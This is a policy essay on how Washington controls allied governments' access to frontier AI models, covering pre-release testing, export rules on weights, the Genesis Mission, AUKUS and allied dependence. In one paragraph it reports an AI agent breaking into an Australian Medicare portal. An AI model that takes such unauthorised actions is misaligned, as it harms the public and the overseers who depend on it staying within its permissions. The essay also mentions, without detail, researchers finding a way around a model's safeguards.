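Ten days before the withdrawal, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive them. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

Conner, an American policy analyst, argues that the government has created a licensing system anyway. His evidence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* is what happened after the June withdrawal. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began on 26 June with a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed to this voluntarily, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that didn't. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration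 had approved a broad launch.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for the scheme in August but has not published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) leaves open whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This uncertainty may matter more to an allied government than the weeks lost in June, because the government can't tell in advance whether its testers will see the next model or what they would have to do to qualify.

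TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic gave the model to comparable American organisations before release but withheld it from AISI. Anthropic hasn't explained why, and there is no public evidence that the secret framework required it. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. So Britain still had early access to at least one leading company's models, at that company's discretion.

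### Chips, computing time and the Genesis Mission

The US government has been more willing to sell chips to allies than to guarantee them access to models. The Gulf projects depend on these sales. In late June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals. Axios presents this as the new pattern of American alliances, in which a country can be a trusted partner for supply chains but not for the strongest models.

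In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that links the supercomputers and data of American national laboratories into one platform for AI research. Sofi (2026) argues in *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs — Then Locked Allies Out* (War on the Rocks) that the programme left out Australia and Britain, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. The pact's second part, Pillar II, covers advanced technologies such as AI and autonomous submarines. Some of that work, such as training a model to interpret sonar, could take computing power that few places outside the American laboratories have.

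Sofi supports his argument by comparing the arrangements for American and foreign partners. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, all of them American by his account, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American companies can use an established type of research contract with rules on security and intellectual property. The executive order covers foreign partners in one sentence, which mentions exploring collaboration "to the extent appropriate". Sofi wants Congress to open the same contracts to AUKUS governments, with terms that keep a model trained on Australian submarine data under Australian control.

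Sofi is right that AUKUS partners lack a standing arrangement like the one American companies have, but the official documents show that "locked out" is too strong. Two months before Trump launched Genesis, the US and UK used their memorandum to promise a renewed partnership between the Department of Energy and the British science ministry, including "compute collaboration". The memorandum also provided for joint projects to receive time on both countries' research computers. The department has long let foreign scientists compete for time on its largest supercomputers for open research. But the memorandum is not binding, Australia is not a party to it, and its section on AI makes no provision for classified defence work.

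It is less clear whether Washington meant to exclude them. Sofi thinks the omission reflects Washington's priorities, but he also points out that Genesis is not a defence programme and that AUKUS was never designed to extend to the Department of Energy. The United States Studies Centre's *Impact and effort* (2026) finds that AUKUS Pillar II is making progress, despite complaints that it is trying to do too much.

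Security would complicate Sofi's remedy. The United States and Australia don't recognise each other's clearances, he writes, so officials would have to vet every researcher twice. If OpenAI or Anthropic brought their newest models onto the platform, the department would also have to keep allied users away from the weights. Sofi thinks the department could extend the sealed compartments and audit records that its laboratories already use for classified research.

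### Export law on model weights

Under American export law, a company needs a licence to send some sensitive goods, software or technical data abroad. No rule covered model weights specifically until January 2025, when the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a scale hardly any model had reached at the time, unless their weights were already public. Companies in 18 close partner countries, including Britain, Australia and Japan, could receive the controlled weights without a licence if they met certain conditions. The Commerce Department would normally refuse licences for most other countries.

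On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the rule on weights, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. No general rule on weights appears to have replaced it.

The Commerce Department can still act case by case. The June order relied on the department's authority over emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese analysis that cites Reuters. RUSI quotes the order's reference to "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to American security. A developer that wanted to place weights with an ally might therefore need no licence today but need one next week. The Biden rule was stricter on paper, but under it Britain and Australia would at least have known in advance how they would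 be treated.

The legal basis for the department's June order is doubtful. Fable 5's customers receive its answers but not its weights, and export experts told Reuters that remote use of a model may not count as an export. The department's earlier guidance treated remote use of software as a service. Just Security also treats weights and outputs as different problems. Washington lifted the order within three weeks, apparently before any court had ruled on the question.

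No ally holds a frontier model's weights, probably more because the companies that own them have good commercial reasons to keep them than because of the law. American companies run models in data centres on allied soil, but they control those copies. On joint training, the US–UK memorandum goes no further than developing models for fields such as medicine and fusion energy, which could be useful but are far from a shared frontier model.

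### Dependency or weakness

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the bridge-power memo, cite the June order to support the memo's argument that mid-sized countries must either depend on foreign models or fall behind. They warn that if a country like Sweden falls behind, its companies could at worst be shut out of entire industries and its armed forces could lose their credibility.

In cyber defence, a country without a model like Mythos may miss flaws that a better-equipped attacker finds, but using one makes it dependent on a private company's permission and a foreign government's licence. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey add that access gives a country no say in how developers train a model or how fast they move. They think a joint project would give its members that influence, but concede that it would not produce any chips.

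Governments can depend less on a single foreign supplier without giving up advanced AI. While it waited for Mythos, the EU had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. A second American supplier protects a customer against one company's decisions, but not against the US government's. A government can also run an open model on its own machines, though it will be some months behind the frontier. Researchers at the University of Surrey advise Britain to focus on running AI locally instead of trying to build a frontier model. They also want governments to negotiate guarantees of access with each other, because a commercial contract can't bind the supplier's government.

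The value of such a guarantee is uncertain. Truman's promise of full atomic cooperation with Britain lasted less than a year. A guarantee would be more credible if the ally had something to withhold in return, as the Dutch do with ASML's machines, but few allies are in that position.

*The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus* (Giambertoni, 2026), a RAND study of US cooperation with the EU, judges each option by its value to the United States, but calls European scepticism about dependence "neither irrational nor hostile". Giambertoni finds that the two sides have dialogue, joint research and investment, but no strategic partnership, meaning a lasting arrangement that gives each side something it couldn't efficiently get alone and some protection from political swings.

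She tests possible forms of cooperation against four futures, which differ in whether general-purpose or specialised AI earns most of the money and in how openly developers release advanced models. Compatible testing and standards would be worthwhile in all four, as would a secure supply of the machines that print chips. She recommends starting both efforts now, and neither would require anyone to share a model's weights. The value of three other efforts depends on which future arrives, so she suggests watching the performance gap between closed and open models and the profit margins of general-purpose and specialised AI companies.

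Australia's complaint is that it was not informed promptly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into an Australian portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, Information Age reported in November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Australia had signed its memorandum with Britain weeks before the breach. That agreement helps the two governments share information, but it does not require American companies to tell either of them about incidents.

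### Washington's reasons for caution

American officials had some grounds for restricting Mythos. A small group of unauthorised users from a private online forum got into the model on the day in April that Anthropic announced its limited release to about 50 organisations, according to a Bloomberg story carried by The Edge Singapore. An intelligence service could presumably have done at least as well. Later that month the White House opposed a wider release because of security concerns and a shortage of computing power, according to TNW's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*.

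The June order came after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government needed a few weeks to strengthen its own systems before the model became widely available. Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was also worried about military and intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

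These are reasons to restrict a model, but they don't explain why the restriction should depend on nationality. An American criminal could use a way round the safeguards just as well as a foreign one. Barring foreigners reduces the number of possible attackers, but it also shuts out foreign defenders, including the people in London who test the safeguards. There is no public evidence that an allied government had leaked Mythos.

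The cause of the order is disputed, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Some people say Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If so, the order may have been as much about who decides which allies get access as about the security risk.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Five Eyes countries jointly warned in late June that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was only months away. Four of the five governments had just lost the right to use Mythos 5 without an American licence.

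Restrictions also give customers a reason to look elsewhere. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has a system that switches between publicly available models, which it advertises as offering frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Lawfare reports that in late 2024 Chinese open models had under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61 per cent of use among its top models. This shows that allies have alternatives, but not that the order drove them to Chinese models, since the rise began long before June and covers only one service.

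Washington could instead set security conditions for each foreign organisation, as Anthropic did when it expanded access to Mythos. Governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme at the G7 summit in June, according to Chatham House. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should help design the controls rather than have them imposed. According to the Fudan analysis, the United States is likely to require its inner circle to accept American technical standards, security rules and information-sharing. A British hospital or a Swedish power company might accept those terms readily, but Washington would still decide which organisations counted as trusted.
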